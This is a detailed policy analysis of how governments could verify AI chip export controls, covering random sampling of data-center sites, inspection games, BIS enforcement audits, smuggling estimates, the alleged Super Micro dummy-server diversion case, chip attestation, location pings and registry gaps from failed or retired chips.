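The plan with 420 visits meets the 95% goal for a randomly chosen chip, but its auditors never visit the small sites. A diverter who knew this could take all 40,000 chips at those sites with no risk of detection.

The plan with 132 visits, or 22 a month, would have at least a 93% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips, wherever a diverter took them from. It needs only 12 visits to small sites, because a diverter would have to empty 100 of them to collect 10,000 chips. This plan is cheaper and safer for a government worried mainly about large clusters, but it would often miss the loss of a few hundred chips.

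### Choosing sites, then chips

Auditors have to make two choices, which statisticians call two-stage sampling. They first draw m of the M sites at random and then draw k chips to check at each one. Suppose a diverter has taken a fraction f of the chips at one site and left dummies in their place. The chance of finding at least one dummy is

(m/M) × [1 − (1 − f)^k]

The first factor is the chance of visiting the right site, and no number of checks at other sites can raise it. If the diverter has instead taken the same fraction f from every site, the chance is

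1 − (1 − f)^(mk)

Here only the total number of checks, mk, matters.

For example, suppose two million chips are spread evenly over 200 sites and a diverter takes 10,000 of them, either all from one site or 50 from each site.

| Plan | Total chips checked | Chance of detection, all from one site | Chance of detection, 50 from every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 20 sites, check 23 chips at each | 460 | 10% | 90% |
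| Visit 180 sites, check 1 chip at each | 180 | 90% | 59% |
| Visit 180 sites, check 3 chips at each | 540 | 90% | 93% |

*Own calculation, assuming that dummies fill the gaps and a close check always exposes them.*

The first plan works only against a diverter who takes a few chips from every site. The third plan catches both kinds of diverter. It also has a better than 90% chance of catching one who splits the theft evenly among any number of sites in between.

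A simple random sample of 460 chips from the whole registry would lead auditors to about 180 sites anyway. Travel is therefore the expensive part of the plan, and once auditors are at a site, it makes sense to check more than the minimum. If the diverter leaves empty racks instead of dummies, counting the servers is enough to expose the emptied site.

### An opponent who knows the plan

These probabilities assume that auditors choose sites at random. Suppose they rank the 200 sites by risk and always visit the top 180. A diverter who learns the ranking can take all 10,000 chips from one of the other 20, and the chance of detection falls from 90% to zero.

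Game theorists study this kind of contest as an inspection game. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analyzed an early version for arms control in 1962, and Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty later applied such games to nuclear safeguards. In a basic version, an owner decides whether to comply or divert while an inspector decides whether to visit. In each cell of this table, the inspector's payoff comes first and the owner's second:

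| | Owner complies | Owner diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −21, −40 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −100, +10 |

*Illustrative payoffs in arbitrary units. A visit costs the inspector 1, and a diversion costs 20 if the inspector detects it and 100 otherwise.*

No fixed choice is stable. If the inspector always visits, the owner complies, and the visits are a waste. If the inspector therefore stops visiting, the owner diverts. The solution is for both to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. If the inspector visits with probability x, the owner's expected payoff from diverting is

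10(1 − x) − 40x

This is zero when x = 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. By the same reasoning, the owner diverts with a probability of 1.25%, because the inspector then gains nothing by changing the number of visits.

Knowing the 20% figure does not help an owner who cannot predict the date of a visit. An inspector can publicly commit to a slightly higher rate, such as 21%. Diverting chips then has a negative expected payoff, so a rational owner complies. The inspector still has to keep the actual choices secret.

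The required rate is the owner's gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. A larger gain therefore requires more frequent visits, which is a good reason to visit large data centers more often. With a gain of 60 and the same penalty of 40, the rate would be 60%.

Trusted owners need fewer visits if they have more to lose. A big cloud company that would lose access to new chips might face a penalty of 990 for a gain of 10, and a 1% chance of a visit would be enough to deter it. The chance cannot be zero, because the penalty would then never apply. If the 20 lowest-risk sites in the 200-site example belong to such companies, moving two of the 180 visits to them would give each a 10% chance of a visit and leave each of the other 180 sites with a 99% chance (own calculations).

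Dresher's game adds time. In the smallest version, the inspector can visit once, in either of two periods, and the owner can cheat once and knows whether the visit has already taken place. The inspector scores 1 for catching the owner and −1 for missing a violation. The inspector's best strategy is to visit in the first period with a probability of one-third, because an owner who has already had the visit can cheat in the second without being caught.

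Auditors should therefore be able to return to a site they have just inspected. This raises the number of visits needed, since some visits will be repeats. Auditors would need 460 visits instead of 180 to have a 90% chance of reaching a particular site among 200. The rate that Aarne and Grunewald propose would be enough, because it implies 840 visits in six months for two million chips (own calculations).

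### What BIS can inspect today

BIS conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year, in which officials visit foreign buyers of all kinds of controlled goods. The auditor proposal would require 840 visits a year per million chips, so BIS's entire capacity would cover about 1.8 million chips. According to Aarne and Grunewald, BIS has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

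Besides its staffing problems, the agency has had trouble selecting and documenting checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May, examined checks meant to keep goods from reaching Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Specialists chose which shipments to check by searching millions of records, largely by hand. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, another went back as far as five years, and none made a risk assessment. The case system lacked supporting records for 111 of the 157 checks the inspector general reviewed. For seven of those 111, staff could not find any documents, including the trip report.

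BIS replied that comparing its checks with all US exports is misleading, because most exports are outside its authority. It also pointed out that almost 20% of the checks related to Russia and Belarus (132 of 676) had an unsatisfactory result, which it took as evidence that the checks work. Officials found signs of a violation in 38 of those 132 checks and could not complete the other 94. Specialists had picked the shipments to check because they looked suspicious, so the results are weak evidence about the shipments they did not pick. BIS could estimate the overall rate of diversion only if it also checked some shipments at random.

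The inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would encourage staff to rush. Rushing is a reasonable worry, but BIS can calculate a target that isn't arbitrary once it chooses a goal quantity and a detection probability.

A later audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted 174 checks in fiscal year 2024 on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong, or about one for every 10,000 exports. Of the 642 checks that BIS had opened over five years, 99 were still open in its system, and BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which managers learned only from the audit.

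BIS was also slow to act on bad results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that, of the companies involved in 94 incomplete checks related to Russia and Belarus, BIS had left 15 off its internal watch list and added another 19 only after the office's auditors asked. Poor follow-up weakens deterrence as much as too few visits. In the inspection game, if BIS acted on only half of the diversions inspectors found, the visit rate needed to deter the owner would double from 20% to 40% (own calculation). Private auditors could make the visits, but BIS would still have to punish the violators.

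### Visits compared with remote checks

Remote location checks may be a cheaper way to supplement BIS's capacity. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, assesses the main ways to verify where chips are and concludes that only physical inspections and checks based on signal delay are robust enough to rely on. Its simulations covered more than 10 million scenarios, and Tavenner reports that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them.

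The cost gap between audits and signal checks should widen as the number of chips grows. Auditing ten million chips would cost $25 million a year, at least twice the estimated cost of running the servers for signal checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reserving on-site visits for high-risk exports. CSET would use inspections mainly to investigate chips that the signal checks flag.

That division of labor makes sense once the signal checks exist and most chips support them. Until then, visits have the advantage of working on any chip without new firmware. Some random visits would still be worthwhile after that, because a diverter who could fake the signals would never trigger an investigation.

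### Auditors who depend on the companies they inspect

The importer would choose and pay the auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to inspect less carefully. An auditor that reports a diversion may lose the client, and other importers may avoid a firm with a reputation for finding problems. Competition would lower the price of audits, but it could reward the least thorough firms.

Aarne and Grunewald answer that BIS would accredit the auditing firms, approve their audit plans and penalize any firm that does not carry out its plan. Auditors would compete on efficiency, but they would have to meet BIS's standards.

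This works well against auditors who skip visits, since BIS can ask for photographs and travel records. It works less well against auditors who make every visit but ignore what they see, because their reports would look just like those of an honest auditor at an honest site. To tell them apart, BIS would need to reinspect some of the same sites soon afterwards.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that such measures can work. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported false readings that met the legal limits. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit,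 and the plants reduced their pollution.

BIS could copy all three measures by charging importers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and repeating some of the visits. Repeating 5% of the 840 visits a year per million chips would mean 42 repeat visits. If an auditor falsified 20 reports in a year, there would be a 64% chance that BIS repeated at least one of those visits (own calculation). BIS should also draw the sites and dates itself, since an auditor who chooses them could warn the client.

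Manufacturers are a doubtful choice of auditor because they would be inspecting their own customers. For the signal checks, CSET recommends that an independent, BIS-certified organization run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The same rule would make sense for auditors who visit data centers.

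## Chips diverted to China and the dummy servers shown to inspectors

Smugglers have moved so many AI chips to China that a small random sample from a chip registry should have exposed the losses. But in the largest known case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers prepared fake servers to show inspectors. Random sampling would have led inspectors to those servers quickly but would not have helped them recognize that the servers were fake.

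### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

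Epoch AI combined two methods. The diversion method starts from public allegations, totaling about 282,000 H100e, that chips left the legitimate supply chain in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI discounted these for errors, then scaled them up to account for unreported smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The resale method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise openly. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a median of 700,000.

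Both methods depend on guesses. For the diversion method, Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling has been discovered (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end), with a median of 25% based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases involved 200,000 H100e, the total would be 250,000 at a discovery rate of 80% and 2 million at 10% (own calculation). Two companies' cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged total. The resale method assumes that a seller sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips in a normal year.

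The two medians are fairly close, but the two sets of evidence share some cases. Averaging the methods also narrowed the final range, which is justified only if their errors are independent.

In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. They simulated smuggling through shell companies and real cloud companies acting as fronts. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's median for 2024 is 169,000 chips, but its resale method borrows many of their assumptions, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

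Smuggling seems to have continued since then. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, including through purchases by universities.

### What a random sample would have found

Suppose a registry had listed every AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, and inspectors could always tell whether a chip was in its declared location.

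| Epoch AI's estimate | Computing power smuggled | Chips smuggled | Share of all chips | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 H100e | 211,000 | 1.0% | 220 |
| Median | 660,000 H100e | 466,000 | 2.3% | 99 |
| High | 1.6 million H100e | 1,086,000 | 5.4% | 42 |

*Own calculation of the last two columns, with the simple formula, for a 90% detection probability, a stock of 20.2 million chips and a perfect test.*

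At the median estimate, 99 inspections would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. A registry limited to US exports would list fewer chips, so the smuggled share would be higher and fewer inspections would be needed.

A larger sample could also help estimate how many chips are missing. If 2.3% were missing, 1,000 random inspections would find about 23 of them. That would narrow the 90% range to roughly 310,000–620,000 chips (own calculation), compared with 211,000–1,086,000 in Epoch AI's simulations. Inspectors would first have to exclude mismatches with innocent causes. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing-center study, a year of unreported repairs would add four or five mismatches to the sample.

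Nvidia has already done something close to a stock check at Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's simulation allows that none of those chips may have gone to China. But if they were missing, checking five of the 136,000 at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip (own calculation).

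### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. It alleges that a logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion paid for about 80,000 chips.

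Prosecutors allege that the group set up thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical copies, where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. The group allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker putting new labels and serial-number stickers on the dummies and packing them in Super Micro's boxes.

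Super Micro's compliance staff had stopped shipments and begun audits, but prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reports an allegation that Sun supplied photos and videos of the dummy servers while one auditor was away being entertained at Company-1's expense. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

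The case has produced one conviction so far. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to Freifeld, citing the court docket (2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*), and obstruction of justice (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Patel also reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027.

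*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun has admitted to conspiracy, but Constantin attributes the details about the dummy servers to the indictment, so they remain allegations.

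### Why a larger sample may not help

If half of Company-1's servers had gone to China, a random sample of four would have had a 94% chance of including at least one dummy (own calculation). Detection would then depend on the test's sensitivity, q.

As in the opening section, if N of S chips are missing, the detection probability over n independent checks is

1 − (1 − qN/S)^n

This table applies the formula to Epoch AI's median estimate, with 2.3% of the world's chips missing:

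| Test sensitivity (q) | Inspections for a 90% detection probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99 |
| 50% | 199 |
| 10% | 997 |
| 1% | About 10,000 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

*Own calculation, assuming independent checks.*

Halving the test's sensitivity doubles the required sample, which is manageable. But if an auditor accepts photographs of labelled servers, the sensitivity is zero, because a good dummy looks the same as a real server in a photograph.

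The formula also assumes that each dummy has its own separate chance of passing. That is unlikely when the same people made all the dummies and the same inspector checks them in the same way. If the inspector's method misses one, it will probably miss the rest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the forgeries are good enough to fool the inspector every time, and a 50% chance that they always fail:

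| Inspections | Detection probability if each dummy passes or fails separately | Detection probability if all dummies pass or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 68% | 45% |
| 199 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

*Own calculation, with 2.3% of chips missing and an average test sensitivity of 50% in both columns.*

In the right-hand column, the inspector gains almost nothing from the last 900 checks. A badly calibrated scale in a plutonium plant poses the same problem, because repeated weighing does not remove the error. An inspector who is unsure whether a test can be fooled should spend the extra time on a different kind of test.

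Advance notice of a visit has a similar effect, because an owner who fills the gaps at a site before inspectors arrive will pass every check there. Suppose an owner has ten sites with 1,000 registered chips each, has diverted 1,000 chips, and can relabel the rest. The remaining 9,000 chips can fill any nine sites, so with enough notice the owner could pass inspections at nine sites on the same day. Inspectors would have to visit all ten at once to expose the shortfall.

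Surprise visits would cost less than simultaneous ones. If one of the ten sites is empty and the owner does not know where the inspectors will go, a single visit has a 10% chance of finding it, and visits to nine different sites have a 90% chance (own calculation). Simultaneous visits are most useful when the owner has only a few sites, or when the first visit would alert the other sites.

### Powering on the chips

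The best defense against dummies is to test for something that only the real chip can do. In cryptographic attestation, the inspector sends the powered-on chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A non-working copy cannot produce a signature, and a recording of an old response would contain the wrong number.

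A relabelled chip also fails attestation because it can sign only with its own key, so an owner cannot show the same chip at two sites under different serial numbers. The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks before the test, since the real chip could otherwise send its answer from somewhere else.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and attestation for confirmation, because attestation takes more time. At a place like Company-1's warehouse, the inspector could have skipped the screening. If half the servers there were dummies, powering on four at random would have been enough. But boxed servers need electricity, cooling and someone to connect them. An inspector could bring portable test equipment or have the chosen servers taken to a nearby data center under supervision.

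Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key it uses for attestation. The same technique might work on every chip of that model, which would be another shared error. They propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, and their prototype recognized up to 100% of chips in small tests.

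Avellar and Grunewald also recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them on arrival. For video inspections, they recommend that the auditor give unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack, so that staff cannot rely on a recording. They still rate video below an in-person visit, because an owner could stage the scene or generate it with AI.

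None of this helps if the auditor is part of the scheme or isn't there. The random assignment and repeat visits described in the previous section would address both problems better than any instrument.

### Location pings as a check of every chip

Location pings are the signal-delay checks described earlier, in which trusted servers time a chip's replies. If every chip replied to them, a government might not need to sample chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed combining pings with a central registry, so the government would know which chips should be replying.

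Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away (own calculation), which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip could be far away or on a slow network.

CSET's 2026 report, which favored pings over inspections on cost, required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation were not secure enough. Pings met all four criteria, but they are much less precise than a visit and can help show only that a chip is in the right country, not the right building. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US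 Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported chips, but it is not yet law. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, and Rehman wrote in November that the defense bill's final text was due in December. Inspections, company attestations or pings could satisfy the Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

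Nvidia has given no start date for its own requirement that foreign cloud providers verify where their chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. A smuggler who buys through resellers may not need that status.

### The chips that do not answer

Pings reach only running, connected chips, so neither the dummies nor genuine servers in Company-1's warehouse would have replied. Missing replies alone would therefore not have exposed the alleged scheme. A rule that chips must start replying within, say, 90 days of delivery would have made missing replies suspicious after that deadline.

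Many honest owners also have chips in storage. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Some data centers are permanently cut off from outside networks for security. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says on-site audits are the option for these data centers.

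Replies can also be false. A cheater could use fast connections or, as Avellar and Grunewald note, take control of one of the servers that time the replies. Someone who had extracted a chip's key might also be able to answer from the declared country after the chip had left. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many timing servers near high-risk countries and tying each chip to a registered location. A successful method of faking replies could cover thousands of chips, so even checking every chip every day might not expose it.

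Pings would still make sampling much more efficient. Suppose that 10,000 of a million exported chips are missing, as in the mail-in plan, and that 900,000 chips reply from the right area. If all the missing chips are among the 100,000 that don't reply, they make up 10% of that group. Inspectors would then need 22 random checks within the group for a 90% chance of finding a missing chip, compared with 230 checks without pings. If the 10,000 missing chips were instead hidden among 600,000 chips in legitimate storage, inspectors would need 140 checks.

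This method saves inspections only if the replies are genuine. If a cheater has instead faked replies for all 10,000 missing chips, inspectors would need another 207 checks among the 900,000 chips that replied (own calculations). A government that wants the same protection against both kinds of cheating would therefore save almost no inspections. A compromise that needs fewer inspections is to check the chips that didn't reply thoroughly and visit a few dozen of the others at random. Thirty such visits would have about a 28% chance of exposing the fake replies, and repeating them every six months would raise that to about 73% over two years.

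## Gaps in the world's chip records and what could be hidden in them

A random sample tests only the chips on a list. A diverter can keep a chip off the list by never registering it, or get it removed by falsely reporting that it has failed. To find out how many chips are missing from the list, inspectors would have to compare it with a separate count of all the chips that factories have made. Nuclear plants make a similar comparison when they calculate material unaccounted for.

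### A material balance for chips

For a country, the balance since its first AI chip is:

chips unaccounted for = made + imported − exported − scrapped − present

Suppose a country that makes no AI chips has imported 500,000, exported 20,000 and scrapped 2,000. It should have 478,000. If inspectors can account for only 476,500, the gap is 1,500 chips. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out.

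In nuclear safeguards, inventory sampling starts from a physical inventory listing, in which a plant reports the type, quantity, form and location of all its material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a confidential "hardware inventory report" for data centers that would cover chips, motherboards, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Listing the other equipment would give inspectors a second way to estimate the number of chips. Krawec rates the idea as hard to carry out for now, because no international body has the power to demand such reports.

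Inspectors count chips instead of weighing them, so if no chips have been diverted, the difference between the records and the count could in principle be exactly zero. In practice, chips fail, are sent away for repair or spend weeks in transit, and people make mistakes in the records.

Transit alone can cause a large gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies mainly on the revenue that chip companies record when they deliver to their immediate customers, which are often server assemblers. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. If each takes four weeks to reach its data center, about 243,000 are in transit at any time, and misjudging the delay by one day changes that estimate by about 8,700 chips (own calculations). A registry could avoid this problem by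 listing the assembler or carrier as the holder until the chip arrives.

Only outsiders have to estimate how many chips are made, since manufacturers know their own output. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's shipments from the company's revenue and chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's own figure of 7 million GPUs from its two main recent product generations, through October 2025. If the assumed prices were 1% too high, the estimate would miss about 70,000 of those chips (own calculation).

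Epoch AI has already made such an error. According to its *Changelog*, its code used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered the estimated number of chips. Correcting the bug pushed the estimate for two models above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. That is a sensible way to estimate the market, but a treaty inspector could not use an estimate adjusted to fit Nvidia's figures to check whether Nvidia reported them honestly. Records from memory makers would be a better check. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need.

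### The 4.5 million chips without a named owner

In the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have no named owner. Of these, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to "other" owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) implies the same figure, since it describes about 1 million H100e as around 5% of the total. Epoch AI separately counts about 20 million physical chips shipped by late 2025, so the total is a fair estimate in either unit.

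The breakdown by owner is less reliable as a count of chips. The 3.36 million H100e would be 1.5 million chips if they were all Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, and 10 million if they were all older chips a third as fast as an H100 (own calculations). As chips get faster, each one also counts as more H100e. The 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 amounted to 2 million H100e. A real balance would have to count physical chips by model. The calculations below treat the stock as 20.2 million chips.

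Chips can be untraced without being missing. Epoch AI works from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and its "other" category is what remains after it subtracts the owners it can identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Locations are harder to establish than owners. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the world's stock, although it looked only for large ones.

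Bookkeeping errors can also inflate the remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. The mistake had added about 1 million nonexistent H100e, roughly 100 times the 10,000 chips that the mail-in inspection plan aims to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say when they took their figures, so the 3.36 million may still include the error.

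Two weeks after that correction, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data. Its median estimate was that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Before the change, the data probably credited many of these chips to the buyers outside China who first received them, under the "other" category. The bookkeeping error corrected two weeks earlier was in the same category and was larger than the estimated total of smuggled chips.

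Estimates for a single country can also differ because they measure different things. ChinaTalk puts China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, while Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown puts it at 1.12 million. ChinaTalk's figure includes smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese users rent through the cloud. A treaty would have to specify whether a country's balance covers chips on its territory, chips its companies own or chips its people use.

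### Failed chips as cover for diversion

Some chips fail every year, and an owner could report a working chip as dead and sell it. The registry would then close the chip's entry, so a random sample could never include it.

The number of chips a cheater could hide this way depends on the failure rate that inspectors accept. The replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier is based on data from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025). Researchers followed 448 Nvidia A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days at a supercomputing center in Illinois. Technicians replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults, a total of six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years of operation.

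With so few replacements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 0.97% (95% interval). For a stock of 20.2 million chips, that is 33,000 to 197,000 dead chips a year. The rate may also differ between the two models, since the observed rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s (own calculations). The figures exclude replacements during testing, before the machines entered normal service, when errors were much more frequent. The chips were also only about half used on average, so chips that train large models around the clock may fail more often.

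In 2023, CNAS assumed a failure rate of about 5% for the A100. It based this on Titan, an older supercomputer whose GPUs failed after about three years on average, although the manufacturer's specification implied 16. CNAS assumed that the A100 would also fail about five times as often as its specification implied. The A100s in Illinois failed less often than their specification implied, so 5% looks much too high for that model, at least under similar conditions.

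Other data show how much the rate depends on what counts as a failure. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a year's experience with 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s. Five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU failed and needed replacement. The paper divides these eight parts by the 128 GPUs to get an annual "device failure rate" of 6.25%. The rate for the GPUs alone was 0.78%.

| Basis for the rate | Rate a year | Dead chips a year in a stock of 20.2 million |
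|---|---|---|
| GPUs replaced, Cui and colleagues | 0.45% | 91,000 |
| Nvidia's most favorable A100 specification, cited by CNAS | 0.67% | 135,000 |
| GPUs that failed, *DumpsterCluster* | 0.78% | 158,000 |
| CNAS's assumption for 2023 | 5% | 1,010,000 |
| All failed parts per GPU, *DumpsterCluster* | 6.25% | 1,263,000 |

*Own calculation of the last column.*

If the true annual failure rate is 0.45% but inspectors accept 5%, owners could write off about 919,000 working chips a year. That is about twice the 466,000 physical chips (660,000 H100e) that smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

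Chance has little effect on the total number of failures among 20.2 million chips. If each chip has a 0.45% chance of failing in a year, the expected number of failures is 90,900, with a standard deviation of only about 300. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the accepted failure rate would change the expected number by 20,200, about 67 times the standard deviation, and this error would not average out with more chips.

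Better measurement would help up to a point. Researchers would need about 71,000 chip-years of data, over 50 times as much as Cui and colleagues had, to measure the failure rate closely enough that the uncertainty covers fewer than 10,000 chips (own calculation, for a 95% interval). A cloud company with 100,000 chips could collect that in under nine months, but its result might not apply to another owner's chips, which could be older or hotter. Any owner whose chips last longer than average could also report diverted chips as failed without exceeding the accepted rate. An owner with 100,000 chips, a true failure rate of 0.45% and an accepted rate of 1% could divert 550 chips every year.

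### Requiring owners to hand in dead chips

Inspectors can avoid relying on a failure rate by requiring owners to hand in every dead chip. The CNAS registry would require owners to report chips that they resell, destroy or lose, but these reports can be false. Under a hand-in rule, the registry would keep a chip's entry open until inspectors or the manufacturer received the chip and matched its serial number to the entry. An owner who had sold the chip could not close its entry, so a random sample could still include that chip.

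At the 0.45% rate, owners worldwide would hand in about 1,750 chips a week. If each check took ten minutes, checking them all would take about 15,000 hours a year (own calculations). Manufacturers could do some of the checks, since they already receive faulty hardware for repair.

A chip that does not start cannot prove its identity with its cryptographic key. The four A100s that failed in Illinois would have had this problem. A cheater could buy a dead chip from somebody else, relabel it and hand it in instead of a working one. Inspectors would need to look for an identity mark inside the chip or use one of the hardware tests described earlier, if any of them works without power. They should also keep or destroy every chip they accept, so nobody can hand in the same one twice. If a fire or shipwreck has destroyed the chips, inspectors would have to investigate each loss separately.

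The rule should also cover working chips that owners retire because newer ones are faster. If owners replaced their chips after six years, a steady stock of 20.2 million would produce about 3.4 million retired chips a year, or 37 times the number that failed (own calculation). Old chips are still useful. The V100s in *DumpsterCluster* ran large language models, and the paper's title gives their price as $60 each. A treaty that counted retired chips as scrap without collecting them would let owners build up a large unregistered stock.

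### Honest mistakes in the registry

Even without diversion, some registered chips will not be where the registry lists them, and repairs are one likely cause. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI systems, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. These failures include hardware other than GPUs, and most of the failed hardware probably returns to service. But a chip may be out for repair on the day of an inspection, or the vendor may have replaced it with one that has a different serial number.

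If 10,000 of 20.2 million registered chips were missing, a random sample of 4,650 would have a 90% chance of including at least one and would include 2.3 on average. If 0.1% of the other entries were wrong through honest error, the same sample would include about five more mismatches. Even with no diversion, these errors would create a 99% chance of at least one mismatch, so inspectors could not treat a single missing chip as proof of diversion.

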